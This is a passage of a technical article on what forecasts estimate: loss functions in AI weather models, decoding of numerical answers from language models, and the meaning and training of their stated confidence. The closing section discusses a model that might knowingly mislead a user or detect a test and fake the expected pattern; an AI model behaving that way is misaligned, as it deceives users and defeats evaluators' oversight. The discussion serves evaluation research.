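which is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that varies half as much as the weather scores 0.75, and one that varies as much as the weather scores 1.00. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so training shrinks them most.

To remove this incentive, Subich and colleagues split the squared error at each spatial scale into two parts:

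$$(\sigma-1)^2+2\sigma(1-\rho).$$

The first part of the loss penalises the wrong amount of variation, and the second penalises features in the wrong place. A model can reduce the second part by shrinking $\sigma$. The new loss replaces the $\sigma$ in that part with $\sigma^2$ or 1, whichever is larger, so shrinking $\sigma$ no longer helps and the best $\sigma$ is 1 regardless of the correlation.

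They then trained GraphCast further with this loss, which took about 26 days on one graphics processor. Five days ahead, the original had lost a quarter of the real variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. The new version kept its detail down to about 160 km, below which it produced too much variation. The original also predicted an unrealistically weak Hurricane Ian five days ahead. Across the 2022 storm season, the new version largely removed the extra weakness in GraphCast's tropical cyclones, but it placed them no more accurately. *FastNet* (2025) reports a similar change in another model, whose squared-error version underestimated a hurricane's peak winds. Further training with a modified loss recovered the storm's structure. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calls the loss function "the single most consequential design choice" in an AI weather system.

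*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how forecasting averages affects predictions of extremes. It compared three AI models with the European Centre's physics-based model, HRES, whose single run simulates one way the weather could develop. The table shows the ratio of monthly records each model forecast over land in 2022 to those that occurred.

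| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Even a perfect forecast of the mean would predict too few records. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and the existing record is two standard deviations above average, so that about 2.3% of outcomes break it. If the correct means have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes, they exceed the record only 0.6% of the time, which gives about 0.27 predicted records for every actual one. A low count therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned little about extremes.

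The ranking of the four models depended on the score. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the occasions on which a record occurred, HRES generally came first. Like reviewing a builder's forecasts only for the jobs that ran late, this is a mistake because it rewards anyone who predicts extremes too often. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that is consistent for the mean but counts only the region beyond the record. On that score, Aurora generally came first, and HRES did worse than all three AI models at longer range. This second score penalizes false alarms more than misses. If the forecast is $d$ degrees below the record and the outcome is $d$ degrees above it, the penalty is $d^2$. If the forecast is $d$ degrees above the record and the outcome is $d$ degrees below it, the penalty is $3d^2$.

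Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration and found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, with somewhat less in Pangu-Weather's. Most of the disagreement between the scores came from comparing forecasts of a mean or median with a single simulated outcome. The comparison covers only one year, and its weather data are closely tied to HRES, which may slightly favour that model.

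The training loss identifies which functional a model estimates, but the quantity it estimates depends on the training data. AI models tend to forecast too much drizzle and too little extreme rain, and *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) traces this partly to the loss and partly to the training data. The usual data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that relies on a physics model's approximations of how rain forms. Retraining the European Centre's AI model on satellite measurements of rain, with the same kind of loss, reduced both errors. The original model had been estimating ERA5's rainfall values, which differ from the rain that fell.

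### One distribution, several outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. During its initial training, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and is graded by the log score on the token that came next. The model gets its best average score by matching how often each continuation follows such text, so its probabilities approach those frequencies. Training therefore fits a whole distribution, and the number a user sees also depends on the *decoding*, the procedure that turns those probabilities into one output.

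*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts how many stars a customer gave a keyboard. The model assigns a probability of 30% to one star, 30% to three and 40% to five. *Greedy decoding*, which picks the most likely token at each step, gives 5. Random sampling gives 1, 3 or 5 with those probabilities. The average of many samples approaches 3.2, and their median is 3. The table shows how each output would score if the model's probabilities were correct.

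| Output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, 5 | 6.00 | 1.80 | 40% |
| One random sample | 5.52 | 1.80 | 34% |
| Median of many samples, 3 | 2.80 | 1.40 | 30% |
| Mean of many samples, 3.2 | 2.76 | 1.44 | 0% |

A single random sample doesn't summarise the distribution it is drawn from. Its expected squared error is twice the variance, because the sample and the outcome vary independently. An evaluator who asks once and gets 1 learns very little about the model's estimate.

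Greedy decoding finds the most likely rating here because each rating is a single token. It can miss the mode when a number takes several tokens. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and gives a 12% probability to each of the numbers from 11 to 15 and 40% to 25. The first digit has a 60% chance of being 1, so greedy decoding starts with 1 and ends on a number with a 12% probability, although 25 is more than three times as likely.

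The *temperature* setting also changes the distribution, sharpening it when set below 1 and flattening it when set above 1. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of five stars rises from 40% to 61%, and the mean of the samples rises from 3.2 to 3.8. The average of samples from a deployed model is therefore the mean of the distribution its settings produce.

### Choosing the summary deliberately

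Lukasik and colleagues proposed regression-aware inference, which draws several samples from the model and reports their mean if the evaluator uses squared error or their median if the evaluator uses absolute error. They tested it on Google's PaLM-2 models with 16 samples per question. When the models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, replacing greedy decoding with the mean reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On Amazon reviews, the median reduced the largest model's absolute error only from 0.294 to 0.291. Larger models sometimes gave more concentrated distributions, for which the choice between summaries matters less.

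A model can have accurate probabilities and still give a poor greedy answer. If the outcome is 0 with a probability of 51% and 10 otherwise, greedy decoding gives 0, but the mean is 4.9. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, prove that the gap between the greedy answer and the mean can reach half the range of the outcomes even when the model's distribution is perfect. They also show that averaging can produce a large error when the distribution is slightly off. A little misplaced probability on 1,000 gets the same penalty under the log score as the same amount on 100, but it moves the mean much further.

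Their remedy, called RAFT, trains the averaged output directly. If $p(y)$ is the model's probability for the number $y$ and $y^*$ is the correct answer, the loss is

$$\Big(y^*-\sum_y y\,p(y)\Big)^2.$$

This makes the target explicit, but the loss depends only on the mean of the model's distribution. The keyboard model would have the same loss with 80% on three stars and 20% on four as with 45% on one and 55% on five, because both have a mean of 3.2. Greedy decoding would give 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. After such training, an evaluator can't assume that the most likely token is the model's most likely outcome, or that the spread of the probabilities measures its uncertainty.

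Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, keep the log score instead. They train a small model to write a number digit by digit and choose the mean, median or mode afterwards. Three decimal digits can distinguish 1,000 values with ten possible tokens at each step. On standard prediction tasks, the model did about as well as models that output one number directly, and it also gave a full distribution.

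*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) adds a small network that reads the language model's internal states and outputs a single number, without generating text. Su and Lease compared it with the other approaches on six datasets, using four language models. The table gives the average correlation with the correct scores, multiplied by 100, and the root mean squared error as a percentage of each dataset's range.

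| Method | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, number read from the text | 55.0 | 25.1% |
| No extra training, samples averaged | 56.0 | 25.5% |
| Log-score training, number read from the text | 57.2 | 18.9% |
| Log-score training, samples averaged | 61.8 | 17.9% |
| RAFT | 66.1 | 15.7% |
| RELISH | 72.9 | 12.6% |

Without extra training, averaging slightly increased the error, since the mean of a poor distribution is still a poor estimate. Su and Lease trained RELISH with Huber loss, whose target lies between the median and the mean, but they attribute its lead mainly to the design of the added network. When they trained RELISH with squared error, it still beat RAFT, so a better score doesn't by itself show that a method has the right target.

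### Judges that reason before scoring

Many developers use language models as judges that read another model's answer and score it from 1 to 5. A judge usually writes its reasoning first, and the score depends on that reasoning. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, train a judge to write its reasoning and then give the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, TRACT's average correlation with the reference scores on four datasets was 0.650, compared with 0.557 for standard training with reasoning and 0.623 for RAFT without reasoning.

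One of their comparisons isolates the effect of decoding. They trained a model with the log score on reasoning of the kind it writes itself. The correlation was 0.521 when they read the rating from the model's text, and 0.617 when they averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities. Replacing the log score on the final rating with squared error then raised the correlation to 0.650.

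*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training strengthens the ones that are rewarded. The usual reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so a judge that answers 4 when the correct score is 5 gets the same reward as one that answers 1. The best policy under this reward is to give the most likely score, which makes the target the mode. Rewarding a small squared error instead gave a correlation 0.084 higher than ordinary fine-tuning did for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

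Zhang and colleagues also prove that reporting the mean maximises correlation, but so does reporting any increasing linear function of the mean. If a judge moves every score halfway towards 3, its correlation stays the same, although it now gives 4 to answers that deserve 5. High correlations therefore show that a judge ranks and spaces answers well, but not that its scores are means on the original scale.

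### Reading summaries from internal states

An evaluator with access to a model's internal states may not need to sample. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave the small open model Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and asked for the next one. They recorded the internal states of its last eight layers before it had written a digit. They trained *probes*, small networks that predict some property of a model from its internal states.

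One probe predicted the greedy answer, another the mean of 100 samples, and a third their median. For series with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 for the mean and the median and 0.015 for the greedy answer. Guessing the average of the series gave errors of 0.035 for the mean and the median and 0.065 for the greedy answer. Other probes recovered quantiles, and the interquartile ranges calculated from these closely followed those of the samples.

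Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy answer is harder to recover because it results from writing the number digit by digit. The model's internal states contain information about several summaries, and decoding determines which number it gives, so a successful probe for the mean doesn't show that the model reports means. The probes were trained on the model's own samples, so they can be accurate about a distribution that is a poor forecast.

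### A sampling test for deployed models

Evaluators of a commercial model often can't see how its developers trained it, and they can't attach a probe to it. They can still test which summary of the model's repeated answers its best guess resembles. They choose questions with lopsided answers and record the model's stated best guess for each. They then ask each question many times in separate conversations and compute the mean, median, mode and perhaps some quantiles of the answers. If one summary stays closest to the stated guess across many questions, they check it on new ones.

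Suppose a model's sampled answers about a renovation follow the builder's belief, with a median of 10 weeks and a mean of 16.5. With 100 samples, the standard error is about 2.2 weeks for the mean and 1.3 for the median. A stated best guess of 10 weeks matches the median and is three standard errors below the mean. If the standard deviation of the log durations is only 0.5, the mean is 11.3 weeks with a standard error of 0.6. A guess of 10 is then weaker evidence that the model gives the median rather than the mean, and the evaluator needs more samples or more questions. The best guess must also be stable, because a guess that comes from random sampling is another draw and may match the median once by luck.

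A more serious problem is that the samples may not represent the outcomes the model would treat as possible. Next-token training fits the text that follows a question, and that text may contain other people's point forecasts. If every builder in the training data quotes a median of 10 weeks, a model that fits the data perfectly will answer 10 every time, however uncertain renovations are. All the summaries of its samples will then be the same, so the test can't distinguish them.

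Reinforcement learning can remove the spread too. If each sample earns a reward based on its own squared error, every sample does best at the mean, so training pushes them all towards the same number. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead reward each sample for its contribution to the whole set. Their score for a set is

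$$-\frac1K\sum_k\lvert p_k-y\rvert+\frac1{2K^2}\sum_{k,l}\lvert p_k-p_l\rvert,$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the samples and $y$ is the outcome. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards spread. Each sample's reward is the amount by which the score falls when it is removed. If the outcome is 5 and the samples are 3, 4 and 8, the rewards are 0.11, 0.36 and 0.36. The 8 is the furthest from the outcome but earns as much as the 4 because it is the only sample above 5. In a task of predicting how fast code runs, this training raised the rank correlation to 0.66, from 0.60 with the squared-error reward, and it also produced better-calibrated spreads. Two models with equally good average forecasts can therefore have very different sampled distributions, depending on the reward.

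Models also give some numbers more often than others for reasons unrelated to the question. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked models for a number between 1 and 30, where any whole number was a valid answer. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model put 79% of its probability on 17, while the 8-billion-parameter version split almost all of it between 15 and 17. An evaluator who found a similar peak in a forecast might mistake a number the model tends to give anyway for the mode. Asking for the duration in days as well as weeks helps to expose this, because all the usual summaries should be seven times as large in days, but an answer that comes from a bias towards 17 may not be.

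Huang and Liu computed these percentages by scoring the possible answers directly, and they warn that such scores aren't the frequencies of complete replies. Changing the words before the answer can also change the result. The evaluator should therefore sample with the same wording and settings used for the stated guess, and count whole replies where possible.

Rounding also makes the summaries harder to tell apart. A model that rounds to the nearest five weeks will give 10 for both a median of 10 and a mean of 11.3. Rounded samples cluster on convenient numbers, which makes the sample mode especially unreliable. Questions work best when the candidate summaries differ by more than the likely rounding.

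The way a model writes numbers can distort the mean much more than the median. In one of Song and Bahri's formats, the first few tokens give the sign and the power of ten, so one wrong token can produce a huge outlier. If one sample in 1,000 is 10 million instead of 10, the mean rises by about 10,000 and the median hardly changes. Some services prevent such outliers by discarding unlikely tokens, but this can also remove genuine possibilities. If this removes the longest 5% of the builder's durations, the mean falls from 16.5 weeks to 12.9, and the median only from 10 to 9.4.

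When a model reasons before answering, most of the uncertainty may come from which line of reasoning it follows. Suppose it concludes in 60% of attempts that a renovation will take 10 weeks, and in the other 40% that it will take 30. Once it has reached a conclusion, the model may give that number a probability close to 1. Resampling only the final number would make the model look almost certain, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole attempt. The mean across attempts is 18 weeks, which no single attempt gives.

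If outcomes are available, the evaluator can check the samples against them. For example, if only 60% of outcomes fall below the sampled 0.9-quantile, the samples greatly understate the chance of high outcomes. A stated guess may still closely match the samples' median, even though their distribution is a bad forecast.

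## What a language model's stated confidence refers to

Users and developers often ask a language model how confident it is in an answer. If it replies "80%", that could be the probability that this answer is right, or the probability that the model would get the question right on a fresh attempt. An evaluator who assumes the wrong one can give a good estimate a poor score.

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's reasoning and $a$ its answer, with $c=1$ if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A prime marks a fresh attempt at the same question.

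| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model would solve this question on a fresh attempt | $P(c'=1\mid x)$ |
| This answer is right | $P(c=1\mid x,z,a)$ |
| A fresh attempt would give the same answer | $P(a'=a\mid x,a)$ |
| A verifier would accept this answer | $P(V(a)=1\mid x,z,a)$ |

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 80% of attempts and Canberra in the other 20%. If it has just answered Sydney, that answer is wrong, but a new attempt has an 80% chance of giving the same answer and a 20% chance of being right.

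Once the answer is fixed, it is either right or wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that only a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. A stated confidence of 80% then means that about 80% of the answers that look like this one to the model are right.

Training and evaluation usually rely on an automatic verifier to check answers. If the verifier requires an exact match, it may reject a quarter of correct answers for their wording, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right would have a 60% chance of being accepted. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with the probabilities that models assign to the words of their answers. Choices such as the rule for marking answers correct could change which measure looked better.

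A measure's name can also make it unclear which event the measure estimates. "Self-consistency" usually means how often a model's samples agree with one another. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the term for how many of ten samples are correct, which estimates the model's chance of solving the question.

### A difference in information

Suppose a model solves a certain question 60% of the time. Before it starts, it states a confidence of 0.60. After answering, it states 0.85 in two thirds of attempts, when the reasoning went smoothly, and 0.10 in the rest. If 85% of the first group and 10% of the second are right, both kinds of report are calibrated, and the later ones still average 0.60. Their expected Brier scores differ:

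$$\text{before: } 0.6\times0.4=0.24,\qquad \text{after: } \tfrac23(0.85\times0.15)+\tfrac13(0.10\times0.90)=0.115.$$

The early and later reports were equally honest. The early report scored worse because, before answering, the model had no information about which kind of attempt this would be. The gap of 0.125 equals the variance of the later reports around 0.60. Scoring both kinds of report against the 60% success rate would reverse the ranking, with an error of zero for the early report and 0.125 for the later ones.

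Common measures of confidence don't always show which event a confidence report tracks. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and the share that were right. *AUROC* is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a score that depended on each question's true difficulty but not on the answer given. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. This score is ideal for predicting whether the model will solve a question but useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

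To test whether stated confidence refers to the answer or the question, Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and checked whether confidence changed when the answer's meaning changed. In their simulation, a perfect judge of correctness scored 1.00 on this test. Stated confidence, averaged over the models they tested, scored 0.03 on the SciQ question set and 0.07 on PopQA. Kim and Kang likewise found that stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one when they supplied both. So stated confidence can behave like an estimate about the question even when the prompt asks about the answer. On PopQA it was a poor estimate for either, with a calibration error of 0.61. The two events happen equally often overall, so switching from one to the other can't explain an error that large.

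### Training a model to report a chosen event

Developers can choose the event by choosing the training reward. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which encourages guessing. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, asks for a confidence $q$ after the answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best stated confidence $q$ is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. That would not always be true with the log score. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get a reward of 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.5-\log 2$, or $-0.19$. The honest answer would do better only if its chance of being right were above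 about 65%.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. Training on correctness alone gave a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 0.03 with almost the same accuracy. On other kinds of question, the error was 0.46 with correctness alone and 0.21 with RLCR, so the model's confidence was less reliable than on the kind it was trained on.

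Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The model attempts each question 32 times. The penalty for the first report is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the share of those attempts that succeed. The second report is penalized the same way, but against 1 if that attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model also earns a reward for correct answers, so it can't do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

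The two rewards need to start at different times. Training strengthens attempts that score better than the other attempts at the same question. All 32 attempts at a question share the same early target, so similar early reports earn similar rewards, and the model learns little from them. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the early report alone for the first 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

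They compared this with other combinations of timing and target, using the same data and training algorithm. The table gives results on held-out maths problems.

| When the model states confidence | Training target | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After answering (RLCR) | This answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After answering | Success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
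| Before reasoning | Success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| After answering | Average of the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Both (CALIBER) | One for each report | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

For the smaller model, CALIBER's calibration error was 52.5% lower than the best alternative's. For the larger model, it was only slightly lower, at 0.022 compared with 0.023, but that alternative had an AUROC of 0.508, so its confidence did almost nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states its average accuracy would do equally well on calibration error.

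Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, which in theory should matter only for the report made after the model answers. Before the model answers, training on one answer's correctness and training on the success rate have the same ideal report, because the mean minimizes expected squared error and the success rate is the mean of correctness. A single answer's correctness is just a noisier target. After the model answers, the ideal reports differ. In the worked example, training on the success rate would make them about 0.61 and 0.58 instead of 0.85 and 0.10, and the first two differ only because each answer is one of the 32 in its own average. The mixed target in the table would make them about 0.73 and 0.34. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a mixture leaves the best report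 for the question as a whole unchanged. In the worked example, however, answers with a stated confidence of 0.73 would be right 85% of the time.

On maths, swapping the targets made little difference to the smaller model, whose calibration error was 0.024 with swapped targets and 0.028 with matched ones. The larger model's error was 0.087 with swapped targets and 0.022 with matched ones. Matched targets also gave both models a lower error on all three sets of questions unlike the training data. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the smaller model's error was 0.128 with swapped targets and 0.082 with matched ones, and the larger model's was 0.256 and 0.111. The swapped run had 400 steps of initial training, like CALIBER's smaller model but unlike its larger one, so the schedule may account for some of the larger model's improvement with matched targets.

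The comparison has other limits. Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to report using the same maths problems they then reported results on, and the rival methods are simplified versions of published ones. They calculated calibration error only for the later report, but their averages suggest that the larger model's early report is poor. It averaged about 93% on the maths problems, of which the model solved 82%, and about 88% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where the model got 5% right. CALIBER's evidence therefore supports the choice of target much better for the later report than for the early one.

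Models without this training also tend to report their confidence more accurately after answering. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after answering. The later reports were better calibrated and better at picking out correct answers in nearly all settings, though usually by a modest amount, with the largest gains in maths. Kale ran the models without random sampling, so a fresh attempt should give the same answer, and both reports concerned the same event. Having more information after answering explains a better Brier score or AUROC, but a forecaster with little information can still be perfectly calibrated, so the higher calibration error before answering was a real fault.

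### Calibration for a functional

So far, calibration has meant that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This is calibration for the mean. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, define it for any functional $\Gamma$. A forecaster $f$ is calibrated if, for every value $\gamma$ that it reports,

$$\Gamma\big(Y\mid f(X)=\gamma\big)=\gamma.$$

If the builder quotes the median for many jobs like the first renovation, half of the jobs quoted at 10 weeks will take longer than that, and all the jobs quoted at 10 weeks will take 16.5 weeks on average. The quotes are calibrated as estimates of the median but badly calibrated as estimates of the mean.

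Correct forecasts of some functionals can still fail a calibration test. The test pools cases with the same forecast, and mixing their distributions can change a functional such as the variance, as Osband's test showed. Noarov and Roth prove that, under mild conditions, correct forecasts of a continuous functional are always calibrated if and only if the functional is elicitable.

The same condition determines when *multicalibration* is possible. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many groups, such as history questions and maths questions, as well as overall. The variance can be multicalibrated together with the mean, and expected shortfall together with the matching quantile. If a model gives a standard deviation with each numerical estimate, an evaluator should therefore check the two numbers together.

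The chance that an answer is right is a mean, so it doesn't have this problem. But a model might be reporting a different functional of the same yes-or-no event, such as the median. Suppose it states 100% whenever it thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong, and 78% of those answers are right. As probabilities, the reports are 22 points too high, but they are calibrated for the median, which is 1. Models that almost always state near-maximum confidence could be making such yes-or-no calls, but some of them would be miscalibrated even for the median. Before calibration training, Finlay and colleagues' larger model was right on 3.6% of SimpleQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.887, so its most confident answers were nearly all wrong.

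### What the training reward reveals

If honest probabilities earn the best expected reward, the intended functional is clear, but the trained model may still not report it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events with five such rewards. They used the same data and number of training steps each time. The training set had 7,076 questions, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and the test set had 965. Lower is better except in the last column.

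| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), most weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), most weight near one-half | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

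All five rewards have the same ideal report. If the event has probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, the slope of the expected reward is

$$w(q)\,(p-q),$$

which is zero only at $q=p$. The rewards differ in the weight $w(q)$, which determines how strongly training corrects an error. The Brier reward has a weight of 2 everywhere, and the log reward has $1/(q(1-q))$, which grows near 0 and 1. Beta(8,8) has a weight proportional to $q^7(1-q)^7$, so it corrects an error at 10% only about 1/1,300 as strongly as the same error at 50%. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and many good forecasts were low. This may be why the model trained on Beta(8,8) had more than twice the calibration error of the one trained on the log reward.

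The smaller differences are less certain. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score than the Brier-trained ones (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the average AUROC was identical. A more stable difference appeared in a statistical model of the errors, where the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes and the log-trained ones had less bias and less random variation. An evaluator inferring the targets from these records could easily conclude that the models were estimating different things, although the same report was ideal under both rewards.

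A model can also fail to reach the ideal report because it rarely tries it. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning only learns from reports that the model actually makes. If the model states the value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value has expected reward $u_i$, the push towards it is

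$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $J$ is the average reward. Suppose the right report is 0.60 but the model says 0.95 in 99% of attempts and 0.60 in the remaining 1%. The push towards 0.60 is then about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated each value half the time.

Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RLCR. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't rise. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Training the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values before using RLCR or any of four other methods improved both calibration and AUROC.

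The training examples need to include low confidence. In Cacioli's planned experiment, a small Gemma model learned only from questions on which its most common answer was correct, so nearly all the examples had a confidence of 95%. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In an unplanned follow-up that included the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%. This fits the training data, since the model had solved 85% of those questions either every time or never. When it stated 95%, it was right 77% of the time.

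### Imitated phrasing or a stable target?

All of this assumes that stated confidence refers to something. A sceptic could argue that models have only learned that people put phrases like "95% confident" after answers. If so, stated confidence would not refer to any stable quantity, and asking for it in different ways would produce unrelated numbers.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the strongest evidence for this. The model reported its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass earned nothing. The correlations between the three measures were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The number was 90 or higher in 87% of cases, but the model passed on 27% of those questions. If it had given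 its answer a 90% chance of being right, answering would have earned an expected 0.7 points. The numerical score hardly varied, so its correlations with the other measures are hard to interpret, but the passes are difficult to reconcile with reading that score as a probability of being right.

Stated confidence also depends on the scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that confidence distinguished right from wrong answers more efficiently on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale. It also found that models preferred round numbers even on irregular scales, which a habit of writing round numbers would explain.

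Small changes of wording can have much less effect. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet two nearly equivalent requests for confidence on 100 questions, and the answers had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Xia and colleagues also found that stated confidence hardly changed when they reworded the instructions. Their result is weaker evidence for a stable target, because a model that always gave 95% would also show no change.

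The probabilities a model assigns to its own words aren't a fixed standard, because they change with the prompt. When Kim and Kang scored identical answers after different prompts, the average probability was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In one test in *Not One Belief* (2026), the probability of the answer's text rose in 172 of 200 cases while stated confidence stayed the same or fell, but other models behaved differently.

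Evidence from inside the models makes pure imitation less likely. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models form an internal estimate while answering, before being asked for one, and retrieve it later. The estimate contains information that the probabilities of the answer's words don't. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the components that inflate stated confidence in a small Qwen model. Across three rewordings of the confidence question, three or four of the five most important components stayed the same. The internal information is also better than the stated number. In Cacioli's original model, a probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence. So these models have usable information about their own correctness but express it badly.

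A language model's stated confidence may reflect something other than how likely its answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC typically 0.13 higher. For the calibrated probabilities of the answer options, the typical gap was 0.02.

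A model that withheld answers below some level of confidence would produce a similar gap, even if its confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold an answer but had almost no relation to correctness. In Gemma 4, changing the internal activity associated with stated confidence also changed which answers the model withheld.

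When a model says it is "80% confident", it may be describing how ready it is to stand behind its answer. To test this, an evaluator could wait until the model has answered, then vary the penalty announced for a wrong answer before asking for its confidence. A larger penalty should make a sensible model less ready to stand behind its answer without changing the chance that the answer is right.

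## Telling error, dishonesty and a different target apart in AI systems

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, which is wrong.

There are four quite different explanations for an answer like this. The model may have a false belief, perhaps because it has confused Kalai with someone else. It may have sensible beliefs but be answering another target, so that it gives every date a low probability and reports the likeliest. It may know the right date and want the user to believe the wrong one. Or it may have no stable belief, in which case the date depends on chance. ("Belief" here means whatever a model's answers to neutral questions consistently imply. Whether models believe things as people do is a separate matter.)

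A single wrong date fits all four explanations. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change something and see what happens to the answer.

| Explanation | The evaluator changes the question | The evaluator changes the stakes | The evaluator announces a new scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The same wrong date keeps coming back | The date stays the same | The date stays the same, and the model abstains only if it is unsure |
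| Different target | The answer changes when the question names a target, such as a probability | The answer changes if the target depends on the costs of error | The answer moves to whatever the new rule rewards |
| Intent to mislead | The right date appears when a false one would serve no purpose | The answer depends on what the model gains if the user believes it | The answer changes if the new rule makes honesty worthwhile |
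| No stable belief | The date varies without a pattern | The date still varies | The date still varies, though the model may abstain more |

More than one explanation can be true. Deception is also harder to test for than it appears from the table, because a deceptive model that detects a test can produce whatever pattern the evaluator hopes to see.

DeepSeek-V3's next two attempts gave 15 June and 1 January. Three different wrong birthdays rule out a firm false belief about the date and make deception a far-fetched explanation. But it's still unclear why the model gave a date at all.

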